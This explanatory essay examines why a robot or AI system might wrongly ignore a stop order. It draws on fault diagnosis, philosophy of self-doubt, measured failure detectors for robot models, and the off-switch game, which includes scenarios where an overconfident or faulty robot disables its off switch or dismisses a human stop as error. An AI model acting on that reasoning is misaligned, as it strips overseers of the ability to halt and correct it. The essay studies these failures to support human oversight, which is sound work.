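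The 29% also depends on the operator having a separate view of the robot. An operator who sees only the robot's reported position will often miss the faults that the self-check misses. If the operator orders a stop in only 20% of the missions with such faults, 20 faulty missions and 194 healthy ones will have both an "all well" report and a stop order, so the chance of a fault in such a mission falls to about 9%.

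### Units that test one another

The calculation above requires knowing how often each party is wrong. A model from computer engineering shows how much one can work out without those figures. Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien published it in 1967, and *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025) calls it one of the two most prominent models of its kind.

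*Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017) describes a model in which the units of a computer system test one another, and each test ends in a pass or a fail. A result is reliable if and only if the unit running the test is fault-free, because a faulty tester may report either result. Someone outside the system collects the results and tries to work out which units are faulty.

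The model's best-known result is that identifying up to t faulty units requires at least 2t + 1 units in total. Duarte and colleagues credit the proof to Hakimi and Amin (1974), who add that at least t other units must test each one. With only 2t units, there could be two equal groups in which every unit passes the members of its own group and fails those of the other. These results would appear if either group were faulty and gave false results, so nobody could tell which group was at fault.

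Identifying one faulty unit requires at least three units. Suppose A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, and B is faulty. A and C are healthy, so A reports that B is faulty and C reports that A is healthy. B could report either result for C.

The person reading the results knows only that at most one unit is faulty. C has passed A. If A were faulty, C would be faulty too, because a healthy C would have failed A. That would make two faulty units, so A must be healthy. A's report that B is faulty is therefore reliable, whatever B reports.

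The argument fails if more than one machine is faulty. Suppose B and C are both faulty, B passes C, and C passes A. The same results could occur if only B were faulty, so the reader wrongly clears C. A common-cause fault can easily produce several faults at once. For instance, three navigation computers that run the same program may all fail together, and adding more copies won't help.

Suppose two units test each other and each reports that the other is faulty. Either could be the faulty one, and the test results would be the same. *The Component Diagnosability of General Networks* (2021) gives the general condition for telling two explanations apart, which is that a unit healthy under both must test a unit faulty under only one. Here each unit is faulty under one of the explanations, so neither can carry out that test.

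A robot and an operator who disagree are in a similar position. The stop order implies that the robot is faulty, but the robot's software has found no fault and treats the order as a mistake. The comparison is only an illustration, because a healthy unit in the model never errs, whereas a competent operator sometimes stops a healthy robot. The model also leaves out how often each party fails. The 29% calculation uses those frequencies, which is why it is more informative when there are only two parties, but someone other than the robot has to supply them.

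A ceiling camera could settle the disagreement, as could a radio beacon fixed to the floor or a second person who can see the robot. If the camera shows the inspection robot in the packing area, and at most one of the three sources is faulty, then the robot is at fault. But the camera must not share the robot's error. For example, a program that labels the camera's picture with the position the robot reports would again place the robot in the permitted aisle.

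Someone or something must still draw the right conclusion from this evidence. In the 1967 model, a person or device outside the system did this. Duarte and colleagues describe a 1984 version in which every healthy unit collects the results and works out for itself which units are faulty. That version does not guarantee that faulty units will reach the right conclusion, so a faulty robot could receive the camera's report and still conclude that it was fine. It is therefore safer to make the comparison outside the robot.

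### The pilot who feels clear-headed

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in people. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, imagines a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Hypoxia impairs reasoning, but a pilot who has it can feel normal or even unusually confident, so feeling clear-headed is very weak evidence that she is reasoning well. Elga argues that she should become much less confident in her calculation, even if she made no mistake.

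Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which concerns a person's reasoning rather than directly concerning its subject, in this case the fuel. It gives her a reason to doubt her answer, but someone on the ground who does the same calculation from the same readings has no reason to doubt it. Similarly, news that the inspection robot's position estimate may have drifted gives the robot a reason to doubt which aisle it is in, but doesn't give the operator on the gallery one.

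Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, considers whether a person in this position could reason their way out of the doubt. In his example, a man solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug. Four in five people are susceptible to it, and they almost always get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. He might argue that his answer plainly follows from the puzzle, so he must be among the fifth who are immune. Christensen thinks this is irrational, because he could give the same argument if the drug had affected him. He must put his original reasoning aside, at least partly, even if it was correct.

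A robot makes the same mistake if it reasons that its position estimate must be sound because it is in the permitted aisle and a robot with a bad estimate would be somewhere else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes two positions on which the pilot should stay confident. Some philosophers say that she should dismiss the warning because her readings really do support her conclusion. Others say that she should believe she has enough fuel and also believe that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz points out that the second position has an awkward consequence, because the pilot could count each of her confident conclusions as a success and build up an excellent record without ever checking one. The robot's log, with its apparently perfect coverage, contains the same mistake.

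Someone who sets aside suspect reasoning must still decide how confident to be. One answer is to treat their own judgement as an instrument and ask how often it is right when it gives this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a version of this from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush. If a person believes a claim with confidence x, and claims of that kind are true with probability y when the person has confidence x, then the person should believe the claim with confidence y.

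The robot in the worked example calculates a 99.2% chance that it is healthy. It is actually healthy in only 194 of the 274 missions in which it reaches that figure, or about 71%. By Roush's rule, its confidence should fall to 71%. The robot can follow this rule without knowing what its fault is, if someone gives it the 71% figure.

A reasoner can consistently believe itself unreliable only up to a point. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, distinguish someone who is merely unreliable from an "anti-expert", who tends to believe what is false. An unreliable person should hold weaker beliefs. Egan and Elga argue that it is never reasonable to consider oneself an anti-expert, and that someone with evidence of being one should suspend judgement instead.

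If a robot knows that it is 99.2% sure it is healthy, it can't consistently also assign a 29% chance to that verdict being wrong. The verdict is wrong exactly when the robot is faulty, and the robot has put that chance at 0.8%. One of the numbers has to change, but consistency doesn't determine which. The Encyclopedia's entry on self-doubt objects to Egan and Elga's view because someone who never admits any chance of currently being unreliable seems to have no reason to revise their beliefs. Roush's rule avoids this by comparing the belief with a frequency in the world.

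Christensen retells Egan and Elga's example of a navigator who is reliably wrong about which way to turn, and who stays wrong when he tries to compensate. Egan and Elga advise him to form no belief about the turn. For a wheeled robot, the nearest equivalent is to stand still, as a stop order requires. A fixed-wing drone cannot do this because it must keep flying in some direction. Christensen discusses a person in a comparable position, whose judgements reflect a bias he can neither correct nor stop acting on. He suggests that the most rational attitude available to such a person may be to believe himself unreliable, even though this is inconsistent.

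### Doubting the decision to defer

A reasoner that may be faulty may also fail to defer when it should. If hypoxia may have spoiled a pilot's fuel calculation, it may also have spoiled her judgement about how to respond to the risk of hypoxia. Elga avoids the problem in a footnote by assuming that hypoxia leaves this judgement intact. An engineer can't assume the same about a robot whose task planning and fault handling run on the same computer.

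Adding checks to watch the first one helps much less when a single fault can damage them all. In the worked example, 100 faults escape the self-check, and 90 of them damaged it. If a second check has the same detection rates for each kind of fault, and its misses are otherwise independent, it will catch 9 of the 10 ordinary faults but only 9 of the 90 that damaged the self-check. That leaves 82 undetected, and a third check leaves about 73. If each new check caught half of the remaining faults, 50 would be left after the second check and 25 after the third.

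The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio uses the regress to argue against giving way to self-doubt at all. Her argument, as explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with a rule to believe what the evidence supports except when one's reasoning may be impaired. Evidence of impairment can cast doubt on that rule too, so it needs its own exception. Ranking the rules doesn't help, because applying the ranking requires a further rule. The series either never ends or ends with a rule that no doubt can overturn. If such a rule is acceptable, she asks, why can't it simply be to believe what the evidence supports?

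Elga replies that the rule about responding to self-doubt is itself exempt from doubt. Christensen instead holds that the rule applies even to someone who has good reason to doubt it. His view implies that people may have to follow a rule they no longer think rational. This is a real problem for a theory of rational belief, but a fairly small one for a robot, whose designers need it to stop whether or not it judges stopping to be rational. In *Second guessing*, Roush (2009) claims that her framework also gives a principled point at which to stop questioning oneself.

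Schoenfield argues in *Deferring to Doubt* that defenders of giving way to self-doubt cannot justify a principle that tells people to abandon their beliefs in cases like the pilot's but does not also recommend scepticism about everything. A robot that followed such a sceptical principle would never leave its charging station, since it might always have an undetected fault. The Encyclopedia's entry on higher-order evidence gives a possible answer from Christensen and Katia Vavova, which is that people should revise a belief when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, not merely because they lack independent reason to trust themselves. On this view, the standing 2% risk of a fault needn't keep the robot at its station. A stop order is different because it is specific evidence from someone else that this mission has gone wrong.

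One can also avoid much of the regress in practice by adopting a rule while one's judgement is still sound. Before take-off, a pilot can decide to put on an oxygen mask above a certain altitude, however well she feels. A piloting magazine that Elga quotes similarly advises that hypoxia should be "feared, planned-for and anticipated". In the air, the pilot needn't judge whether her thinking is impaired, because the rule depends on the altimeter. A robot's designers can likewise decide in advance that it will stop whenever it receives a stop order, whatever its self-check reports.

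But the pilot must still remember the rule, read the altimeter correctly and recognise that the rule applies. Christensen considers a drug that might also distort a person's memory of what they believed before taking it. Someone who knows this can't safely rely on even a vivid memory of their earlier judgement. In a robot, the fault may have corrupted the memory that stores the rule, or the software may fail to recognise an order to stop.

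Exceptions that depend on the robot's own estimates make this worse, because each one gives a fault another way to block the stop. The factory robot's designers also adopted the fire-doorway rule in advance, but they left the robot to judge whether it was in a doorway.

Setting a rule in advance reduces how much the machine has to judge correctly, especially if the rule is simple. For example, a relay can carry out the rule "stop when the current in this circuit stops" without estimating the robot's position, remembering earlier decisions or assessing the operator. A recall command can't be that simple because the robot still has to work out where to go.

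## How well do robots and the models that drive them detect their own failures?

The earlier example assumed, for illustration, that the self-check caught half of all faults. Most measured figures come from robot arms that learn their movements from demonstrations. These arms fail often enough for researchers to record hundreds of failures and count how many a detector catches.

Older self-assessment methods (e.g. Israelsen and Ahmed; Burghouts and colleagues) suit robots in which an engineer can examine the planner or object recogniser separately.

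A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "pick up the lid and place it on the pot", into robot movements without a separate planner. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in these models, reports that they succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks they were trained on and 30–60% of the time on new ones.

In this research, a failure means that the robot did not complete its task, which is narrower than a malfunction. Knocking over a glass doesn't count as a failure if the arm still finishes the job, but running out of time does, even if the arm did everything right.

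### A small network that reads a larger one

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list from the last layer is then converted into the robot's movements. The detector in *SAFE* copies that list just before the conversion and feeds it to a second, much smaller network of one or two layers, which outputs a single failure score. This second network adds less than a millisecond to each step.

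To train it, the researchers recorded successful and failed runs of several tasks and labelled each run only with its outcome. One version of the detector scores every step separately and adds up the results:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here e is the list of numbers at each step, g is the small network, and σ converts its output to a value between 0 and 1. The total rises during every run, but training makes it rise faster in runs that fail. The other version stores information from earlier steps and gives a new score between 0 and 1 at each step.

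The idea came from plotting the large network's internal numbers. In one set of simulated tasks, failed runs of quite different tasks ended up in the same region of the plot. One run stayed outside that region while the robot carried a pot normally and entered it after the robot dropped the pot. The same kind of plot for a real arm showed no clear separation. The researchers suspect this is because the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

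A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. In one of the simulators, a run ends when the robot succeeds or when time runs out, so the failed runs are always the longest. A program that only counted seconds would separate them perfectly from the successful ones. The researchers therefore compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

### Setting the alarm threshold

An alarm goes off when a score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that calculates it from past runs without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. In the simplest form, an engineer collects successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and picks a threshold that few of those scores exceed.

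Suppose there are 19 reference runs and the threshold is the highest score among them. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it comes top and raises a false alarm is therefore one in 20, or 5%. With n reference runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

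k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes over time, because a total score that keeps rising would eventually cross any fixed threshold. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin, chosen so that a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α.

This guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. A 5% false-alarm rate also does not mean that 95% of alarms are correct, because that share depends partly on how many runs fail.

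The guarantee also requires that new runs resemble the reference runs. When the researchers took their reference runs from familiar tasks and tested the detector on new tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five sets of tests.

### From familiar tasks to new ones

Researchers often compare failure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. This measure doesn't require choosing a score threshold above which a run counts as a failure. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

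The researchers ran the real-robot test on a Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. They recorded 30 successes and 30 failures of each task. They ran the test five times, each time using ten tasks for training and holding back three, chosen at random, as new. The table shows the average AUROC for both versions of their detector and for two simpler methods.

| Method | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
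|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, adding up scores | 81% | 78% | 87% | 64% |
| Small network with memory | 82% | 77% | 77% | 59% |
| Similarity to recorded successes and failures | 81% | 74% | 80% | 60% |
| Probabilities the model gives its own outputs | 56% | 62% | 54% | 49% |

(The simulation figures in the last row cover two of the four simulated set-ups, because the method doesn't work with every model.)

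In simulation, the best detectors did only a few percentage points worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. On the real arm, the best detector gave the failed run a higher failure score than the successful run in 87% of comparisons on familiar tasks, but in only 64% on new tasks. This drop matters because these robots also fail most often on new tasks.

The real-arm test is also more convincing because each task had as many failures as successes, so a detector gained nothing by recognising which tasks were hard. In simulation, some tasks failed far more often than others. With one model in simulation, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The researchers describe this as forecasting, but the arm had barely moved, so the detector may have recognised a difficult task or an awkward starting position. Recognising either would be useful before starting, but it isn't evidence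 that the detector can tell when something goes wrong.

### Detection without recorded failures

Recording failures on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous, so the detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) learns only from the demonstrations used to train the robot and from some successful runs. It raises an alarm if either of its two checks is triggered.

The first check measures how unusual the network's last-layer numbers are, using the Mahalanobis distance D:

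D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current list of numbers, μ is the average list over the training data, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and which ones vary together. Dividing by the usual variation gives a lot of weight to a small departure in a direction where the training data hardly varied.

The second check compares the model's successive plans. In most of these tests, the larger of the two models planned 20 movements, carried out the first ten, and then planned 20 more. The last ten movements of each plan therefore cover the same period as the first ten of the next. Large differences between them that persist over several plans suggest that the model is failing at the task.

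Seligmann and colleagues tested two models, X-VLA and π0.5, on six tasks with real robots. They set each check's threshold from 20 successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the combined results for five of the tasks. (For the sixth, the paper prints identical figures for both models, which looks like a mistake.)

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
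|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The two checks often caught different failures. When X-VLA worked on the drawer, comparing plans caught 40% of failures and the distance check caught 96%. When π0.5 worked in the kitchen, comparing plans caught 89% and the distance check caught only 1%. According to the paper, comparing plans works well when a failing robot makes fast, jerky movements, while the distance check does better when the robot keeps repeating the same attempt.

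False alarms often exceeded the 5% target. One reason is that two checks with a 5% rate each can produce nearly 10% between them. Another is the very small number of reference runs. With 20 runs and a 5% target, the formula above puts the threshold at the highest reference score. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 runs falls in the top tenth of all successful runs, in which case a single check has a false-alarm rate above 10%. But bad luck of this kind would rarely produce the 33% in the drawer task. One unusually high reference score has the opposite effect, raising the threshold and making the detector miss failures.

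Some of the good figures are also weak evidence, such as the 0% false-alarm rate for X-VLA on Stack T. A rival method that never raised an alarm for X-VLA on that task was right in only 2% of runs, so only about 2% of the runs succeeded. The false-alarm rate is therefore based on a handful of successful runs at most.

The detector added only one to three milliseconds to each planning step, so it is fast enough to use. More seriously, it can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the internal numbers look normal and successive plans agree. Of the failures in these tests, this comes closest to a machine that wrongly judges itself healthy. Seligmann and colleagues warn that robots working around people cannot rely on the detector alone for safety.

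### Does the alarm come in time?

A detector can classify runs correctly but too late to prevent harm. Measuring warning time requires deciding when each failure began, which isn't always obvious, because a robot that keeps missing its grasp may still succeed on the next attempt. The annotators for *SAFE* marked each failure at the moment they would have taken over. In some runs that was the end, because the robot seemed to be doing fine until its time ran out.

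Training a failure detector only on whether each run succeeded makes its timing less accurate, because every moment of a failed run is labeled a failure, including the beginning, when the robot may be working normally. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) had people review simulated runs frame by frame and mark where the robot first clearly went wrong. The detector first learned from rough signs of trouble in the planned movements, such as disagreement between successive plans. It then learned from the human markings on the 15% of runs from its training tasks that it was least certain about.

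Ma and colleagues trained their detector on three tasks and tested it on seven others, with 50 runs of each task for each of three models. They calculated AUROC for individual moments instead of whole runs. On the new tasks, their detector reached 90.5% for the model π0, against 76.6% for the better version of the *SAFE* detector. For π0-FAST, the figures were 85.8% and 81.9%. For OpenVLA, an older model, they were 66.5% and 67.7%, so the extra labelling brought no gain.

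At its most accurate threshold, the new detector raised its alarm before the failure began, on average, but many individual alarms may still have come late. The researchers could identify that threshold only after seeing the results, whereas an operator has to choose one beforehand.

In one of the paper's less successful experiments, the detector for π0 learned only from the rough signs of trouble. Its AUROC on new tasks was 30.7%, well below guessing, because it gave higher scores to normal moments than to failing ones. This is probably because π0 tends to fail by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Its successive plans agree, so the failure looks more orderly than normal work.

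In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train their detector on the part of a failed run before the failure begins. They reason that training on the later part mainly helps a detector recognize robots that have already failed. Their method also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. They report up to 30% better early detection on new tasks than the best comparable detector.

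They also choose the threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures, whereas the ordinary conformal guarantee covers only false alarms. An engineer first sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch, and the method then looks for a threshold that meets both targets with high probability.

Testing a failure detector requires recorded failures. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of failures, an engineer needs 29 failed runs, all caught, because a detector that caught only 90% would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Showing that it catches at least 99% takes 299 failed runs, again all caught. Collecting that many failures is easy in a simulator, expensive with a real arm, and unacceptable if a failure could injure someone.

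Podolinsky and colleagues studied failure detection on 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. Whenever their method found a suitable threshold, it met its targets for both false alarms and caught failures in testing, while other methods met both in 57–71% of tests. On tasks unlike those used to set the threshold, their method met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of tests, compared with 0–21% for the others. The paper's abstract gives the 86% for both targets together, so it isn't clear how often the method met the target for caught failures on new tasks. The headline figures don't separate results for real robots from those for simulated ones.

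This is a large improvement, but a false-alarm limit that fails in at least one test in seven is a weak guarantee. An operator also can't tell from the alarm whether the limit holds for the current task.

### The model's own confidence

These detectors are all added to the model, but OpenVLA already produces something that looks like confidence, because it chooses each movement by assigning a probability to every option. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether these probabilities reveal failure, using 100 simulated situations. The model succeeded in 58 of them.

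Failed runs showed lower confidence than successful ones in only 45% of comparisons, slightly worse than chance. The probabilities used on their own in *SAFE* did about as badly on the real arm. This makes sense because such a probability measures how strongly the model prefers one movement to the others, which can stay high when the whole plan has failed. *SAFE* shows simulated runs in which a robot missed its grasp but still made the placing movement while holding nothing.

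Godwin then retrained the model to be more confident in runs that succeed. The training compared moments from a successful and a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through, and penalised the model by

[max(0, 0.2 − c₊ + c₋)]²

where c₊ is its confidence in the successful run and c₋ its confidence in the failed one. The penalty disappears once the successful run leads by at least 0.2. After retraining, the AUROC was 74%.

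The retraining also changed how the robot moved. Its average success rate fell from 58% to 55%, with results of 58%, 54% and 53% in three repetitions. A drop that small could be chance, but any method that alters the controller to improve its self-assessment risks making it worse at the task.

Small networks that used the unchanged model's internal numbers reached 61–64% and did not change its movements. The retrained model did better than the best of them, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1 to +20 percentage points, so its advantage is uncertain. A separate small network may well be the better choice for an engineer.

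The unchanged model therefore contained some information about its coming failure, although its confidence did not reflect it. These results come from simulation, and Godwin did not test an alarm threshold. A better ranking also does not guarantee good calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A model could rank every failed run below every successful one and still give confidence near 95% to a group of runs in which half fail.

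### Asking a language model about itself

A vision-language-action model produces only movements, so an operator can't ask it whether something is wrong. Language models can answer such a question, so researchers can compare a model's internal state with what it reports. They alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and then ask it about the change. Because the researchers made the change themselves, they can check whether the model's answer is right.

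Asking a model to say yes or no to whether it has been disturbed gives misleading results. In 2025, Hahami and colleagues found that apparent success in detecting a disturbance came from a bias towards "yes". Suppose an undisturbed model answers "yes" to "Do you notice a disturbance?" 10% of the time and a disturbed one 60% of the time. If the disturbance also makes the model answer "yes" more often when asked whether ice is hotter than steam, the increase may come from a general bias towards "yes" rather than from detection.

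The same bias would be a problem in a robot that talks to its operator, because a fault that pushed the robot towards "yes" would make it more likely to answer "yes" when asked "Are you working properly?"

Hahami and colleagues got a better result when the model had to identify which of ten sentences they had disturbed. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help the model pick the right sentence, so in this test information about the disturbance must have reached its answer. The same model could therefore succeed or fail at reporting on itself, depending on the question.

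In 2026, Rubin and colleagues found a much wider gap between what a model contained and what it reported. A simple reader outside the model located the disturbance with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. The model was early in training and may not yet have learned to answer such questions, so the result doesn't show that a fully trained model would do as badly. The 88% suggests that at least some can do better.

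Both studies support the idea, which also fits the results from robots, that a system can contain information about a fault without reporting it. Even when a machine reports that all is well, a separate program may be able to find signs of trouble in its internal numbers, as happened with OpenVLA. Using such a program may therefore be more useful than relying on the machine's own report.

However, "present" here means only that a program trained on labelled examples can extract the information. The labels identified which runs had failed or which sentence had changed, and the model itself usually had no such training. Godwin's experiment suggests that training can make a model's own confidence reflect some of this information.

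A reader can also detect only information that the system contains. In the inspection robot that slipped on coolant, it would detect nothing wrong unless the robot had information besides its position estimate, such as images from a camera that showed the packing area.

### Natural faults

Laboratory disturbances are easier to study than natural faults, and probably easier to detect. A researcher can choose how strong a disturbance is and knows when and where it occurs. A natural fault may start too small to notice, then grow over weeks. A detector trained on artificial disturbances may miss it entirely, just as the detector on the real arm lost much of its accuracy on tasks it had not seen.

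Detecting faults is also harder outside the laboratory. In a test with ten sentences, the model can assume that one of them has changed, but a working robot usually has no fault, so the first step is to establish whether there is one. If one case in 1,000 were faulty, a detector that caught 98.3% of faults and raised a false alarm in 1.7% of healthy cases would produce about 17 false alarms for every fault it caught.

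The robot studies have an advantage here because nobody altered the network's internals to cause the failures, although many were still provoked. Seligmann and colleagues attribute their robots' low success rates largely to deliberately unfamiliar set-ups. The failures in these studies are mostly missed grasps, stalls and erratic movements, which a person watching the robot could also see. An engineer can't tell from these results whether the same detectors would pick up a camera that had been knocked two degrees out of alignment.

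Some malfunctions involve no change a detector could pick up. A wrongly learned objective is part of the model from the end of its training, so there is no earlier state without the fault to compare it with. The distance check in *VLA-FAIL* treats anything that resembles the training data as normal. If the people who demonstrated a task took a shortcut through a packing area, a robot that does the same will get a low score and raise no alarm.

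## Would a machine that reasons well accept a stop it thinks mistaken?

Since no detector catches every fault, a robot will sometimes receive a stop order while its own checks find nothing wrong. Deference means following the order anyway. In a mathematical model called the off-switch game, a machine that evaluates its orders has a reason to defer even when it is fairly sure the order is mistaken. But that reason holds only if the machine's estimates are roughly right, and a malfunction can make them wrong.

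### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot built to benefit one person without knowing exactly what that person wants. It has one action in mind, whose value to the person is U, and U may be negative. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
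- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Suppose the person is rational, in the sense of allowing the action unless U is negative. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). The robot compares two averages:

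waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

the better of acting and switching off: max(E[U], 0)

The expected value of waiting, E[max(U, 0)], is never lower than E[U] or 0, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. If the robot gives some probability to a good result and some to a bad one, waiting is strictly better.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant program called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and Rob's estimate of the value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of agreeing, and she then gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel. Asking is then worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40. The advantage of asking has shrunk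 from 8 to 0.5, but Rob should still ask.

All of this depends on a link between the person's decision and U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the shutdown would carry no information about the action, and waiting for it would never beat the better of the other two choices.

### A person who is sometimes wrong

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −2 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. The two averages are now

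acting at once: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

waiting: 0.95p − 2 × 0.05(1 − p) = 1.05p − 0.1

| Chance that the action is good (p) | Acting at once | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | −0.05 | Switch off |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.43 | Wait |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.64 | Wait |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.95 | Act |

The robot bypasses the person once p exceeds about 97.4%. The threshold is the same if the robot decides only after hearing "stop". When p is 97.4%, a stop order lowers the chance that the action is good to two thirds, and a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 balances a one-third chance of losing 2. When p is 99.9%, the chance after the order is still 98%, so the robot attributes the order to human error.

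If the true p is 0.7 but the robot estimates it at 0.999, the robot acts and gets 0.1 on average, where waiting would have given 0.635. It calculated that bypassing the person would gain about 0.05, but doing so lost more than 0.5.

Too little confidence does less harm than too much in this example, at least up to a point. A robot that waits when p really is 0.999 loses only 0.05. But if its estimate falls below about 9.5%, it switches itself off and achieves nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their calculations, making a robot less certain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait. Past a certain point, it also made the robot less useful, and usefulness fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

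The worked case is an instance of a simple rule. If a good action gains G, a bad one loses L, and the person errs with probability ε, waiting is better than acting as long as

p/(1 − p) < (L/G) × (1 − ε)/ε

Here the right-hand side is 2 × 19 = 38, which corresponds to a p of 97.4%. In the second hotel example, Alice gains 45 on average if she likes the hotel and loses only 5 if she doesn't, so her veto can't prevent much loss. Neth calculates that Rob should stop asking once more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, and the rule gives the same figure. An answer could mislead because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. At any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will stop deferring.

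Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a more forgiving kind of human error, in which the chance that the person allows the action is

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

The larger β is, the more erratic the person. If U is half of β, the person wrongly refuses about 38% of the time, and if U is three times β, about 5%. Mistakes are therefore most common when little is at stake. This is plausible for preferences, since few people accidentally agree to something they would hate, but less plausible for malfunctions, because a slow drift in a robot's position can be both dangerous and hard to see from a gallery.

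### The same choice when the robot may be faulty

A stop order during a mission poses a similar problem, with "the robot is faulty" in place of "the action is bad". Suppose that ignoring a justified stop does ten times as much harm as obeying a needless one. If q is the chance of a fault, the expected harm is 10q from ignoring the order and 1 − q from obeying it. The robot should therefore comply when q is greater than 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

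In the earlier example, the chance of a fault after an "all well" report and a stop order was 29%, but a robot that overrated its self-check estimated it at 0.8%. The first figure is well above the threshold for stopping and the second is well below it, so with the same evidence and stakes, a robot using the first would stop and a robot using the second would keep going.

Of the 10,000 missions in that example, 274 had both an "all well" report and a stop order, and the robot was faulty in 80 of those. Obeying every order would lose 194 units, one for each healthy mission interrupted, while ignoring every order would lose 800, which is 606 more. The overconfident robot estimates that only 1.6 of the 274 missions are faulty, so it wrongly calculates that ignoring every order would lose 16 units, 178 fewer than obeying.

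The chance of a fault was about 9% when the operator saw only the robot's reported position. That is almost exactly the threshold, so even a well-calibrated robot would have hardly any reason to prefer obeying.

A designer could try to make up for overconfidence by giving the robot a much larger penalty for ignoring a justified stop than for obeying a mistaken one. The robot with the 0.8% estimate would comply if the ratio of the penalties were above about 121 to 1. But if its software were built to assume that the self-check misses only one fault in a million, the ratio would have to exceed a million to one.

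*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as the same kind of game, except that the robot can also block its own shutdown or cause it. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one good to outrank any amount of another. If a designer ranked obeying a stop above any amount of finished work, the robot's confidence in its work would no longer matter. But the ranking would still be set in the robot's software, which may be what has failed.

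### Errors in the robot's model

A sign error is enough to remove the incentive to defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this in a series of small games. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot infers a person's goals from their behaviour.)

In these games, the robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then takes the risky option whatever the human recommends, because it values that option at 2 or more. As a result, the human loses 50 in one game out of twenty, an average of 2.5 per game. The other games earn at most 2 each, so the human loses overall whatever orders they give.

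Adding a stop order to the game doesn't help. Under the faulty reward, no sensible person would want the robot to stop. The robot's model of the human allows for a random mistake up to 1% of the time, so the robot can dismiss the order as one of those mistakes.

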